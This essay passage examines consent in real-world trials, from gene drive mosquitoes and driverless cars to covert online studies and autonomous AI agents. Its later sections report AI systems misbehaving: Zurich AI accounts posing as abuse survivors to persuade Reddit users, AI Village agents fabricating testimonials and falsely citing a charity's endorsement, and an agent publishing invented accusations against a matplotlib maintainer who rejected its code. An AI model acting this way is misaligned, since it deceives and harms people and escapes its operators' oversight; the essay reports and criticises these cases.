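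A community can therefore refuse in principle, but WHO doesn't prescribe how. It might vote, hold an assembly or leave the decision to its elders. *Providing a policy framework for responsible gene drive research* notes that research groups have started designing their own procedures, which may be biased in favour of the research and which nobody can audit against an official standard. It recommends guidance from a body such as the African Union, WHO or national governments. That seems right, because a group that wants to release mosquitoes should not also decide what counts as a refusal. Before the community is asked, somebody should at least settle who may answer, how much opposition stops the trial, and whether the community can change its mind later.

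Field trials can ask households for more than WHO requires. In Cairns, Australia, the World Mosquito Program released mosquitoes carrying *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that makes them less able to transmit dengue. The program spent two years talking to residents of two communities and then sought written consent from each household, according to *Factors influencing community engagement approaches used in Aedes aegypti management in Cairns*. Staff excluded the homes of the few residents who declined. This respected residents' control over their own gardens, but mosquitoes could still fly in from neighbouring properties. The procedure is best understood as individual consent to the use of property, combined with considerable evidence that the community as a whole agreed.

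### Why a small release of a gene drive may not stay small

All of these mosquitoes except those in Cairns carry changes that fade from the wild population when releases stop. A gene drive is a genetic change that passes to more than half of offspring, so it can spread through a wild population. Most recent designs use CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. When an animal inherits the drive from one parent, the drive cuts the matching chromosome from the other parent, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it. Most of the animal's eggs or sperm then carry the drive.

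A simple model shows how much this matters. Let q be the drive's frequency, meaning its share of all the gene copies at that place in the population. Let d be the probability that a parent with one copy passes it on. If mating is random and the drive does not harm its carriers, the frequency in the next generation is

q′ = q² + 2q(1 − q)d

The first term covers parents with two copies, who make up a fraction q² of the population and always pass the drive on. The second covers parents with one copy, who make up 2q(1 − q) and pass it on with probability d. For an ordinary gene, d is 0.5 and the formula reduces to q′ = q, so a gene that starts at 1% stays at 1%. With d = 0.95, a drive that starts at 1% reaches about 1.9% after one generation.

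| Generation | Ordinary gene, starting at 1% | Drive with d = 0.95, starting at 1% | Drive with d = 0.95, starting at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1% | 1.9% | 0.019% |
| 5 | 1% | 22% | 0.25% |
| 7 | 1% | 58% | 0.89% |
| 10 | 1% | 99% | 5.9% |
| 14 | 1% | over 99.9% | 54% |

The last column is the most worrying for anyone planning a staged release, because starting with a hundred times fewer mosquitoes delays the drive by only about seven generations, or a matter of months. Starting small is a sensible precaution when the effect grows with the number released, as it did on Grand Cayman. With a drive that spreads from low numbers, the size of the first release mainly determines how long people have to notice a problem.

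The model overestimates how easily a drive spreads. Mosquitoes don't mate at random across a continent, a handful of carriers may die by chance, and some mosquitoes may evolve resistance to the cut. Many drives also harm their carriers by design, because they reduce the population by making females infertile or producing too few females. But James and colleagues cite computer models in which a small release is enough to establish a CRISPR drive in a local population. They call such drives "low-threshold".

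This makes the WHO phases hard to apply at the boundary between Phase 1 and Phase 2. Reviewers of an ordinary modified mosquito can approve a small release, look at the results and stop. With a low-threshold drive, approving the small release may amount to approving all the later ones, and some of the people affected will live in places where nobody sought consent. That is why James and colleagues put so much weight on the safety evaluation at the end of laboratory testing.

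The two most influential international bodies have conflicting priorities for gene drive trials. *Providing a policy framework for responsible gene drive research* observes that the Convention on Biological Diversity favours small, localised trials with low environmental risk. WHO wants to know whether fewer people get malaria, which eventually requires large trials. Both are hard to satisfy with a drive that will spread beyond the site of a small trial.

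### Barriers and drives that run down

Researchers have proposed combining different kinds of barrier, much as the 1976 guidelines combined sealed rooms with weakened bacteria. Physical barriers include double doors, nets and traps. Working where an escaped insect would find no mates adds an ecological barrier. *Anopheles gambiae*, the main target of this research, lives only in Africa, so mosquitoes that escaped from a London laboratory would probably die out. The same escape in Burkina Faso could start the sequence in the table. Moving the research to the countries that need it gives them more control over it but removes the ecological barrier.

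Molecular barriers are built into the drive itself. In a split drive, researchers put the DNA-cutting enzyme and the element that spreads at separate places in the genome. The element spreads only in animals that also have the enzyme, whose gene is inherited normally. Over generations, fewer animals have both, so the element's inheritance rate, d, falls back towards 0.5 and it stops spreading. In a daisy-chain drive, one element drives a second, which drives a third, but nothing drives the first, so the elements disappear in order, starting with the first. Researchers have also proposed high-threshold drives, which spread only above a certain frequency in the population. A drive carried by a few escaped mosquitoes should then die out, and people could reverse a local release by adding enough wild mosquitoes to bring the drive below that frequency.

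These designs make staging possible again because the drive eventually dies out, so a trial can end. They are also less attractive in one respect, since a poor country would have to pay for repeated releases, while a self-sustaining drive would in theory continue without further funding. A successful trial of a split drive also would not show how a self-sustaining one would behave after fifty generations, which neighbours of the release would want to know. Ice-minus bacteria posed a similar problem because they had to survive to be useful.

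### Agreement in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria, a research consortium that hopes eventually to use gene drives against malaria, began working in Burkina Faso in 2012 (Target Malaria, 2025). The country has over 12 million malaria cases and close to 30,000 deaths a year, according to Springer Nature Communities' *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa*. The consortium planned to work toward gene drives in steps. The first genetically modified mosquitoes released in Africa, in 2019, tested the researchers and regulators as much as the insects. They were sterile males that carried no gene drive and could not pass on their genes.

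Target Malaria sought the agreement of the villages where it worked, but not the consent of every resident. *Proceedings of an expert workshop on community agreement for gene drive research* (Thizy, Pare Toe and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of its reasoning. The consortium organised the workshop with two African research bodies to examine its procedure and adapt it for gene drives. Participants preferred "community agreement" because "consent" suggests the rights of an individual patient. They defined it as permission for research to proceed on conditions negotiated with the community, "with all relevant stakeholders having provided informed approval".

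They recommended that members of the community help decide where its boundaries lie and choose their own representatives. Researchers should respect elders, headmen and elected leaders but also look for groups those leaders may neglect, such as women. People at the release site would deal with the researchers directly, while people in the wider area where researchers monitor the mosquitoes could agree less directly, for instance through local authorities.

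This is more careful than what happened on Grand Cayman, but the definition doesn't settle the hardest case, in which some stakeholders refuse. If "all relevant stakeholders" must approve, any one of them has a veto; otherwise, the researchers need a rule for overriding those who refuse. The workshop's guiding questions included how to deal with opponents whose views do not represent the community, but did not settle who would judge that. With a gene drive, the relevant communities also change as the mosquitoes spread, so researchers may not be able to identify at the start everyone who needs to agree.

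Critics thought that engagement was replacing consent. Moloo (2018) quotes Target Malaria as saying it is "not logistically possible" to get consent from every person affected. Moloo replies that the effects could reach so many people that consent is both essential and hard to get, and that the agreement of a handful of residents is not enough. In 2019 many organisations signed a letter denouncing the release, and the African Centre for Biodiversity lists the letter among its publications.

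The consortium's defenders can answer that WHO's guidance supports it. If one person in a village can block a malaria trial, that person also has power over everyone else's exposure to malaria. This is a convincing reply to the demand for everyone's consent, but it is less convincing on whether enough people agreed. Sterile males hardly spread beyond the village where they are released, so that village's agreement may be enough, but a gene drive would need the agreement of many more people, and nobody has yet shown how to get it.

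Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) does not fully fill this gap. When the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity met in Egypt in 2018, they debated whether to require it from Indigenous peoples and local communities before anyone releases a gene drive. Under the resulting text, which *Providing a policy framework for responsible gene drive research* quotes, developers should seek or obtain FPIC "where appropriate" and "where applicable in accordance with national circumstances and legislation". These qualifications leave most of the decision to each government. The wording "seek or obtain" also means that a developer can comply by seeking consent, even if the community refuses.

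Thizy and colleagues consider free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) unsuitable for Target Malaria, partly because the consortium does not work in areas with recognised Indigenous peoples. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on which peoples a state recognises. The 2018 debate also covered local communities, and a farming village in Burkina Faso could plausibly be one.

### The 2025 halt

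In July 2025 Target Malaria's team received permits for its second step from Burkina Faso's biosafety and environmental agencies, and approval from a research ethics committee. The villages at the field sites had also agreed. On August 11 researchers released about 16,000 male mosquitoes in the village of Souroukoudingan. The mosquitoes carried a gene that makes nearly all their offspring male, but again no gene drive.

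A week later, police raided the institute where the team worked. Kupferschmidt (2025), in *After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria*, cites minutes of a meeting where scientists complained that officers had treated them like criminals and searched them for mosquitoes in their pockets. On August 22 the research ministry ended all the project's activities in the country. Scientists killed the mosquitoes in the insectary, and a government team sprayed insecticide in the village.

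It is not entirely clear why Burkina Faso ended the project. AFP's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025) describes Target Malaria as the latest non-governmental organisation to come under pressure from the country's military rulers. The Independent (Uganda) reports that disinformation, including unfounded claims that the mosquitoes would spread disease and sterilise people, had turned people against the project. But the project also had serious critics, including a Burkinabè coalition that monitors biotechnology. In APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* (2025), the coalition said that gene drives could wipe out a species and that their effects might be irreversible. The mosquitoes in Souroukoudingan had no gene drive, so the coalition, like the Saami Council, was objecting mainly to where the research was heading.

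The military government that halted the project had also granted its permits, and the biosafety agency that issued one of them works under the ministry that ended the project six weeks later. If a military government lacked the standing to stop the release, it also lacked the standing to authorise it. Steel's argument from legality is little help here, because it assumes a functioning democracy. That leaves the village's agreement, which was probably the best evidence of what the people most exposed wanted but could not override the ministry's decision.

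The government could act on its decision because the new gene, without a drive, had no way to increase its share of the population. Spraying one village was a plausible way to remove most of the insects carrying it. If the males had carried a self-sustaining drive and bred freely for a year, the same order might have achieved very little. A right to withdraw from a gene drive trial is therefore most useful before the first release, and a developer who promises that a community can change its mind later needs to explain how that would work.

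*Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa's malaria research* (Nakkazi, 2025) reports that the halt also disrupted scientists' plans in Uganda. A year later, Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* says that nobody has released gene-drive mosquitoes in Africa and that Target Malaria's Ugandan team has no releases planned. Scientists in Tanzania have developed gene-drive-capable mosquitoes that hinder malaria parasites, but the mosquitoes remain in containment. Equatorial Guinea is considering gene drives with a University of California group.

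Think Global Health argues that developers should supply the mosquitoes and the safety data but leave the trials to independent African institutions, working with regulators and community representatives. This would address the worry that researchers are asking villagers to approve a product the researchers made themselves. It might not have saved the project in Burkina Faso. A national institute was already running the work there, but opponents still saw it as foreign because the eggs came from London and Italy and much of the money came from the Gates Foundation. The proposal also would not settle how to get consent from neighbouring countries. Oxitec could treat its Grand Cayman release as a national matter because its mosquitoes would stay there, but a gene drive released in one West African country could spread to several others whose governments had never agreed to it.

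## Driverless cars and covert online studies, 2012–2026: testing on people who were not asked

Target Malaria spent years seeking villages' agreement before it released any mosquitoes. Companies that test driverless cars and researchers who experiment on websites have seldom consulted the people their tests affect. The companies have usually dealt with state governments instead, and the researchers have usually consulted a university ethics committee, though Facebook relied on the terms that users accept when they open an account.

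### California's three permits

California has licensed tests of autonomous vehicles since September 2014, at first only with a driver behind the wheel. By February 2018, when the state approved rules for testing without a driver, 50 manufacturers had permits, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) replaced these rules in April 2026. A company that wants to run a driverless service now needs three permits in turn, each for a stated set of roads, speeds and weather conditions. The table gives the main requirements for an ordinary car, from the DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* and *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations*.

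| Permit | Who supervises the car | What the company must provide first |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained test driver who can take over at once | Tests in controlled conditions that imitate the intended roads; proof that it can pay $5 million in damages; a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the car is safe) |
| Driverless testing | Staff in remote contact with the car | 50,000 autonomous miles on public roads with a test driver; records of collisions, hard braking and system failures; a safety case; a plan for police and firefighters; written notice to local authorities |
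| Deployment | Staff in remote contact with the car | 50,000 autonomous miles without a driver; records that also cover cars stranded in traffic; a safety case |

This is staged release with some of its criteria fixed in advance, which SPICE and the Florida mosquito trial lacked. But 50,000 miles is too short to reveal much about fatal crashes. Roughly one person dies for every 80 million miles driven in the United States, so a car ten times as dangerous as average would still have a better than 99% chance of finishing the 50,000 miles without killing anyone. The first two stages can expose a car that misreads traffic lights. Rarer dangers will mostly appear later, when many cars share the road with people who never agreed to it.

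### A death in Tempe

In December 2016 California cancelled the registrations of 16 Uber test cars because the company would not apply for a permit. Uber moved its tests to Arizona, where the state required much less and the governor welcomed them. AGS had also moved its bacteria after Monterey refused them, but the new county examined the plan and approved it.

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates crashes, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but that the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving and relied on the test driver to step in, but the driver was looking at a phone. The board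 named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. The governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash.

California's first stage relies on the same safeguard, a person watching a machine that nearly always works. People are bad at this, and they get worse as uneventful miles add up. The same problem can affect an employee who approves an AI agent's emails one by one.

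Uber could not have asked Herzberg beforehand, because nobody knew who would be crossing the road. If anyone could agree to the test on her behalf, it was Arizona's government. Under Steel's view of lawful research, an elected governor could do so. But the state had set almost no conditions on Uber, so its permission did little to protect her.

### San Francisco objects

In California, the DMV licenses driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission licenses companies to carry paying passengers. On August 10, 2023, the commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's transport and fire officials had asked for a slower expansion. Robotaxis had blocked fire engines and driven into emergency scenes, and the fire department had recorded 55 incidents that year. One of the three commissioners who voted in favor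 had worked as a lawyer for Cruise.

Eight days later the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet after several crashes, including one with a fire engine. On October 2 a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, the video that Cruise first showed its officials ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but in 2024 it admitted giving federal regulators a false report about the crash. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

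The main problem was that the state depended on Cruise for much of its evidence. A stage gate gives little protection if the company supplies the results and can leave out the worst of them, much as AGS left a diseased tree out of its permit application. The crash did not prove the city right, because its officials had complained mostly about blocked streets and fire engines. It also did not show that the commission lacked the standing to decide.

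Californian cities still cannot refuse a test. Before driverless testing begins, a company must tell local authorities in writing which roads it will use, when and with how many cars, and give them a contact, but it does not need a reply. Under the rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), local emergency officials can declare a temporary zone, and companies must direct their cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. This would help at a fire, but the city cannot stop the cars from returning the next day. The DMV, not the city, has the power to impose lasting limits on fleet size, location, speed or the weather in which the cars may drive.

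Cities have more power elsewhere. New York City runs its own permit scheme, so it can refuse a company permission to test. In August 2025 its transport department allowed Waymo to test up to eight cars with a specialist behind the wheel.

### Facebook's emotion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the ranked selection of friends' posts on its site. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two researchers with ties to Cornell University, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, wanted to know whether emotions spread through text alone. Software hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden at a given viewing, depending on the user. The software hid posts at random from two control groups.

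Facebook users who saw fewer positive posts went on to use slightly more negative words and slightly fewer positive ones, about one fewer in every thousand words they wrote. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The effect on most users was probably trivial, but it could have been larger than average for a few people who were already depressed, and Facebook had no procedure for excluding them from the study.

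The paper said that accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when opening an account counted as informed consent. Users could not have learned from the policy that this experiment was planned, and they could not withdraw from something they did not know about. Forbes reported that Facebook did not add research to the policy's list of data uses until four months after the experiment. Verma, the editor of the journal that published the paper, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules on human subjects, but that its data collection may not have been fully consistent with the principles behind them.

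Cornell's ethics board did not review the experiment either. It concluded that Hancock had not engaged directly in human research, according to a university statement reproduced in The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study’s Authorship and Review* (2014). The company itself was not bound by the rules. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* lists the lack of consent and the lack of meaningful outside review as the two main complaints.

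In October 2014 Facebook's Mike Schroepfer conceded that the company should have considered non-experimental methods for its mood study and had more senior people review it, according to Fortune's *Facebook changing research methods after controversial mood study* (2014). Facebook set up a review panel of its own employees, which might catch a harmful experiment but cannot represent the users.

### Flawed patches for Linux

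Linux is free software that runs most of the world's servers. Its maintainers, some of them volunteers, check the changes that outsiders propose. In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota used false names to send them a few small patches that appeared to fix minor bugs but were designed to introduce security flaws. They wanted to see whether the maintainers would notice. They planned to reveal each flaw before the code could enter Linux, and none of the flaws got in. After the patches had gone out, the university's ethics board decided that the study was not human research, much as Princeton's board did with its privacy emails.

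In April 2021 another member of the same research group sent patches that looked useless. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, thought they were part of the experiment and banned the whole university from contributing. The group said the patches came from a genuine bug-finding tool. Linux developers then rechecked 435 of the university's past contributions and found that most were sound but 39 needed fixing. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

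The patches took only minutes to read, so the harm came mainly from the loss of trust. Once the maintainers knew that the group had deliberately sent them flawed code, they had to recheck its honest work before accepting it. Open-source maintainers now face a similar problem with contributions from AI agents.

### AI accounts on r/changemyview

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich had AI accounts join these debates without disclosing that they were AI. The Decoder reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas. An archive that the moderators released afterwards contains only 1,532 comments, from 33 accounts, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026).

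For each post, language models wrote sixteen possible replies, another model picked one, and the system posted it after a random delay. The team compared generic replies, replies in the forum's style and personalised ones. To personalise a reply, a model guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes that model's instructions, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy.

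Personalised replies succeeded 18% of the time and generic ones 17%, compared with about 3% for human users. These rates must leave out many of the comments, because the 1,783 comments earned only 137 deltas, a rate of less than 8%. Alpert and Adams (2025) add in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* that the team did not control for bots or deleted posts, so some of the AI's arguments may have persuaded other AIs.

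Jaidka and Ahmed found that the accounts claimed an identity or experience of their own in 43% of the archived comments. One posed as a male survivor of statutory rape and another as a Black man criticising Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The researchers said they had read every comment before it was posted to make sure it was not harmful. If so, a person approved each of these claims, and human review failed to protect the users debating the accounts.

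The team told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on April 26. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes a statement in which the researchers admitted breaking the forum's ban on AI comments. They argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study "unfeasible" and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. A moderator replied that the forum gladly helps researchers who ask first, but that this team had not asked and had manipulated members instead of observing them. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum.

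The university's role is harder to determine. Its ethics committee received the plan in April 2024 as one of four proposed studies, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The committee called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers did not follow it. Alpert and Adams say the researchers also never sought approval for the later move to personalised replies.

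After the moderators complained, the committee gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but it called the risks minimal and thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The university also said that responsibility lay with the team because the lead researcher had left before the study began. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that Zurich's data protection commissioner could not tell whether to investigate the university or individuals. Forum members who wanted to complain would have had no clearer idea who was responsible, especially as the researchers remained anonymous.

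After Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers apologised, decided not to publish, and said they had permanently stopped using the data. The moderators feared that publication would encourage others to do the same, and the decision not to publish may help prevent this. It could not keep the results secret, because a draft had already circulated and other researchers have analysed the archived comments.

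### Would disclosure have spoiled the results?

The Zurich defence is partly convincing, because people read a comment differently when they know a machine wrote it, and the study was about machines that pass as ordinary members. The Minnesota researchers said in their apology that the maintainers would similarly have been on the lookout for bad patches if they had been asked. OpenAI avoided deceiving anyone by using a downloaded copy, but this method could not show whether the people who had posted those opinions would have changed their minds.

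However, the argument justifies hiding only the fact that would change people's behaviour. In one study, all the participants agreed to take part, but the researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026)).

The participants in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) also consented first, and learned at the end who or what had been trying to persuade them. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) had more safeguards. Its participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned that what they read might be inaccurate. The AI still persuaded people, and those who had heard arguments for a conspiracy received corrections before leaving.

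Volunteers in an arranged conversation may behave differently from people defending their own opinions on a forum they know, so these studies do not fully replace the covert one. Facebook has less of an excuse, because it could have invited people into a study of the News Feed without saying which posts it would hide. By a standard calculation, about 157,000 volunteers across the four groups, or roughly one in 5,000 of Facebook's users at the time, would have been enough to detect the main effects reliably.

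Telling the host is separate from telling the participants. If the Zurich team had consulted only the moderators, the users would have seen the same comments. The moderators would probably have refused, but that is not a flaw in the experimental design. The Linux study is a harder case because the maintainers were both the hosts and the people being tested. But the researchers could still have approached one or two senior maintainers who would stay out of the reviews, much as companies authorise mock attacks on their own networks without warning the staff.

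The bioethicist Samia Hurst draws the same distinction in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). Hurst would waive individual consent for low-risk studies on much the same conditions as the international guidelines for health research, but would require researchers to inform participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Researchers would separately need permission from whoever looks after the community, as they would from a school. Hurst thinks posing as a trauma therapist probably meant the Zurich study was no longer low-risk, but admits a committee might not have foreseen it.

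### A city's refusal and a forum's refusal

The car companies in California had a better claim to legitimacy than the Zurich researchers. The city where they drove had not given permission, but a public body with authority over the roads had, and Californians can change their road laws by electing different people. The Zurich researchers had consulted a Swiss ethics committee, which told them to follow the platform's rules. That committee had no authority over Reddit, and Reddit's users have no vote on it.

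A city should not necessarily have the same right as a forum to refuse a test. If r/changemyview refuses a study, the researchers lose one site and the members keep the rules they joined under, but a city that refuses driverless cars also decides for residents who want the rides and for people the cars might have protected from human drivers' mistakes. Roads also cross town lines, so separate local bans could make a regional service impossible. A city has a stronger claim when it wants to set conditions, such as keeping test cars off certain streets or limiting their number until they stop blocking fire engines. San Francisco's request in 2023 was closer to setting conditions than to a ban.

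The two kinds of test also differ in what happens to people afterwards. A pedestrian hurt by a test car in California can claim against the $5 million the company had to secure before testing. Nobody required the Zurich team to set anything aside for the people it deceived, and the forum's moderators had to tell them about the deception.

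## AI agents that contacted strangers, 2025–2026

The Zurich researchers picked the forum where their AI accounts would argue, and they said they had read every comment before posting it. In the AI Village, which the American nonprofit Sage has run since April 1, 2025, the agents chose whom to write to, and for most of 2025 they could email strangers without anyone at Sage reading the messages first.

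### Open-ended goals and real inboxes

Sage started with four agents and asked them to raise as much money as they could for charity. They had raised $1,984 by late September 2025, according to Hawking's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*. Sage now usually sets a new goal every Monday. The agents can install any program on their computers, and their Google accounts let them sign in to many other websites. Binksmith, who co-created the project, says staff normally send only one to four messages a week to steer the agents, because they want to see what agents do on their own.

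Two of the agents' goals in 2025 were to reduce global poverty and to create a popular daily puzzle game. One agent built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and the agents copied a New York Times word game. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that four Claude models then tried to promote both by email, attempting to send about 300 messages to charities and game journalists within two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors or fabrications, including testimonials from teachers who did not exist. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

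Heifer International was the only charity that answered, and it declined twice. One agent nevertheless told the others that Heifer had validated the tool. Agents later claimed in emails that Heifer was deploying it around the world, and they told another charity, GiveDirectly, that Heifer had tested how fast it loaded. Writing the two refusals took Heifer only a few minutes, but the agents then used its name to mislead charities that might have trusted its judgement.

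On Christmas Day 2025, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 was given the goal of doing random acts of kindness and decided to thank famous programmers. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison reconstructs the events from transcripts on the project's website. The agent emailed six paragraphs of praise to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. It found his address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a change to Go's code, which reveals the author's details. In the previous half hour it had thanked Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, who also created programming languages. Another agent thanked The Carpentries, an educational charity.

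Pike responded with a furious public post. The email had disclosed that an AI wrote it and ended with a notice that the system publishes its conversations by default. Anyone who replied without reading that far might have found their reply online.

### From no limit to human approval

At first Sage had no specific limit on emailing strangers. The day after Pike's email, staff told the agents not to send unsolicited messages. In a reply that Willison reprints, Binksmith conceded that Sage should probably have given that instruction when the agents began writing to charities. Sage would have needed the instruction even if it had cut off the agents' accounts, as Willison first thought it should have, because an agent with an open web browser could register for free email elsewhere.

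By June 2026 Sage had replaced the ban with an approval system. Before contacting people or posting on websites meant for humans, an agent must submit the recipient and the text to staff, who approve the request if they expect the message to provide "substantial value to the human recipient". Binksmith explains that agents often overestimated how much people would gain from hearing from them, or did not consider it at all.

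Under this rule, staff judge whether the recipient would benefit, and nobody finds out whether the recipient agrees. Staff can't avoid making some such judgement, because even a request for consent is an unsolicited email. Like Hansson's individual weighing, the rule requires that the email benefit the person it burdens, so an email that was valuable only to Sage's research would fail.

But the people who estimate the benefit also want to run the test, and they have misjudged the benefit before. Binksmith wrote in December that the reaction had been more negative than the staff would have predicted. A well-meaning reviewer might still approve a thank-you note to an eminent programmer. If someone told Sage that they never wanted email from an agent, a sufficiently useful message would still meet the criterion.

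The criterion also leaves out everyone except the recipient. An email could be very useful to a journalist and damaging to the person it describes. Agents also don't need approval to answer people who write to them, or to contact AI agents outside the Village. The first exemption is reasonable when someone wants a conversation, but less so when they write to complain. The second can also affect people, because an outside agent may spend its user's money or fill its user's inbox.

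### The attack on a matplotlib volunteer

Pike could find out who was responsible. The email named the AI Village, and Willison traced the agent's steps within a day. Sage changed its rules afterward. But the signature "Claude Opus 4.5" led some people to blame Anthropic, which makes the model but had not run the test. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh had much less information about who was responsible.

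Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts, downloaded about 130 million times a month. An agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to make the library's code slightly faster. Willison (2026) notes that the agent was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh had written up the task so that beginners could learn from it, and spent longer describing it than making the change would have taken. The project required a human who understood the code to take responsibility for each contribution. Shambaugh closed the agent's request and, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes doing so as routine.

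The agent then researched Shambaugh's past work and published a post of about 1,100 words. In the post, it accused Shambaugh of prejudice against AI, attributed the rejection to insecurity, and presented invented details as fact. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent. The agent later apologised but kept offering code to other projects.

Six days after the attack, someone who claimed to run the agent came forward anonymously. In the statement Shambaugh quotes, the operator described the project as "a kind of social experiment" to find out whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people can install on their own computers. The operator gave it little guidance and, when it reported a comment, usually told it to reply without asking first. The file describing the agent's personality included instructions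 to have strong opinions and not back down. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. After hearing of the complaints, the operator told the agent only to act more professionally.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. One reason to believe the first explanation is that the agent was active day and night for 59 hours, and Shambaugh found that it published the post eight hours into that stretch. How much blame the operator deserves for the post depends on which explanation is true. But if there was an agent, the operator chose to leave it running for six more days.

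As the hosts of the test, matplotlib's maintainers could have consented to it, but they had in effect already refused, because their policy ruled out code from an agent working alone. Even a project that welcomed such code would have agreed only to review it. To get informed consent to what followed, the operator would have had to explain that a barely supervised agent might publish personal attacks on people who rejected its code. If the operator's account is true, nobody had foreseen that risk, which is the problem van de Poel raised with consent to experimental technology.

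The agent did not need Shambaugh's consent to criticise him. A human programmer whose code he had rejected could have posted the same complaint without permission, even anonymously. The agent differed mainly in how little effort the attack took. Shambaugh points out that one person with a hundred agents could do this to thousands of people. A stronger objection than the lack of consent is that a person set up the agent, barely supervised it and could not be found when it caused harm.

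Shambaugh could hardly hold anyone to account. The operator stayed anonymous and had switched between models from several companies, so no one company saw everything the agent did. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, which protected the operator's personal data but not Shambaugh. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes a conditional apology, beginning with the word "if". By contrast, readers knew who was responsible when the news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations that an AI tool had invented. The site withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised.

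Other operators are also hard to find. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) set out to survey and interview the people who ran 1,494 active agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but found a usable email address for only 58 of the agents, about 4%. For 1,180 the only option was a direct message on X, and for the other 256 there was no way to reach anyone. A court or Moltbook itself might be able to identify more operators, because the site shows the X account that claimed each agent. Someone like Shambaugh, who has to start looking on the day of an attack, will probably have a harder time than the researchers did.

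### A shop, a café and more email

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, runs tests that are much easier to trace. In 2026 it put an agent called Luna in charge of a shop in the city, which Axios describes as part store and part social experiment (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). In Stockholm, an agent called Mona manages a café where people still make the coffee (Brooks, *The barista is human*, 2026). Customers who object to an AI manager can go elsewhere.

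Workers have more to lose than customers. Andon Labs therefore employs the shop's staff itself, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection, according to Fortune (2026). When Luna recommended dismissing one of them, people reviewed the decision before it took effect. Job applicants had less protection. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna offered some of them work after one phone call of five to 15 minutes and did not always disclose that it was AI. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* describes an applicant who asked on a video call why the camera was off. Luna answered that it was an AI and had no face. Applicants should be told that they are part of a trial without having to ask, especially when they need the job.

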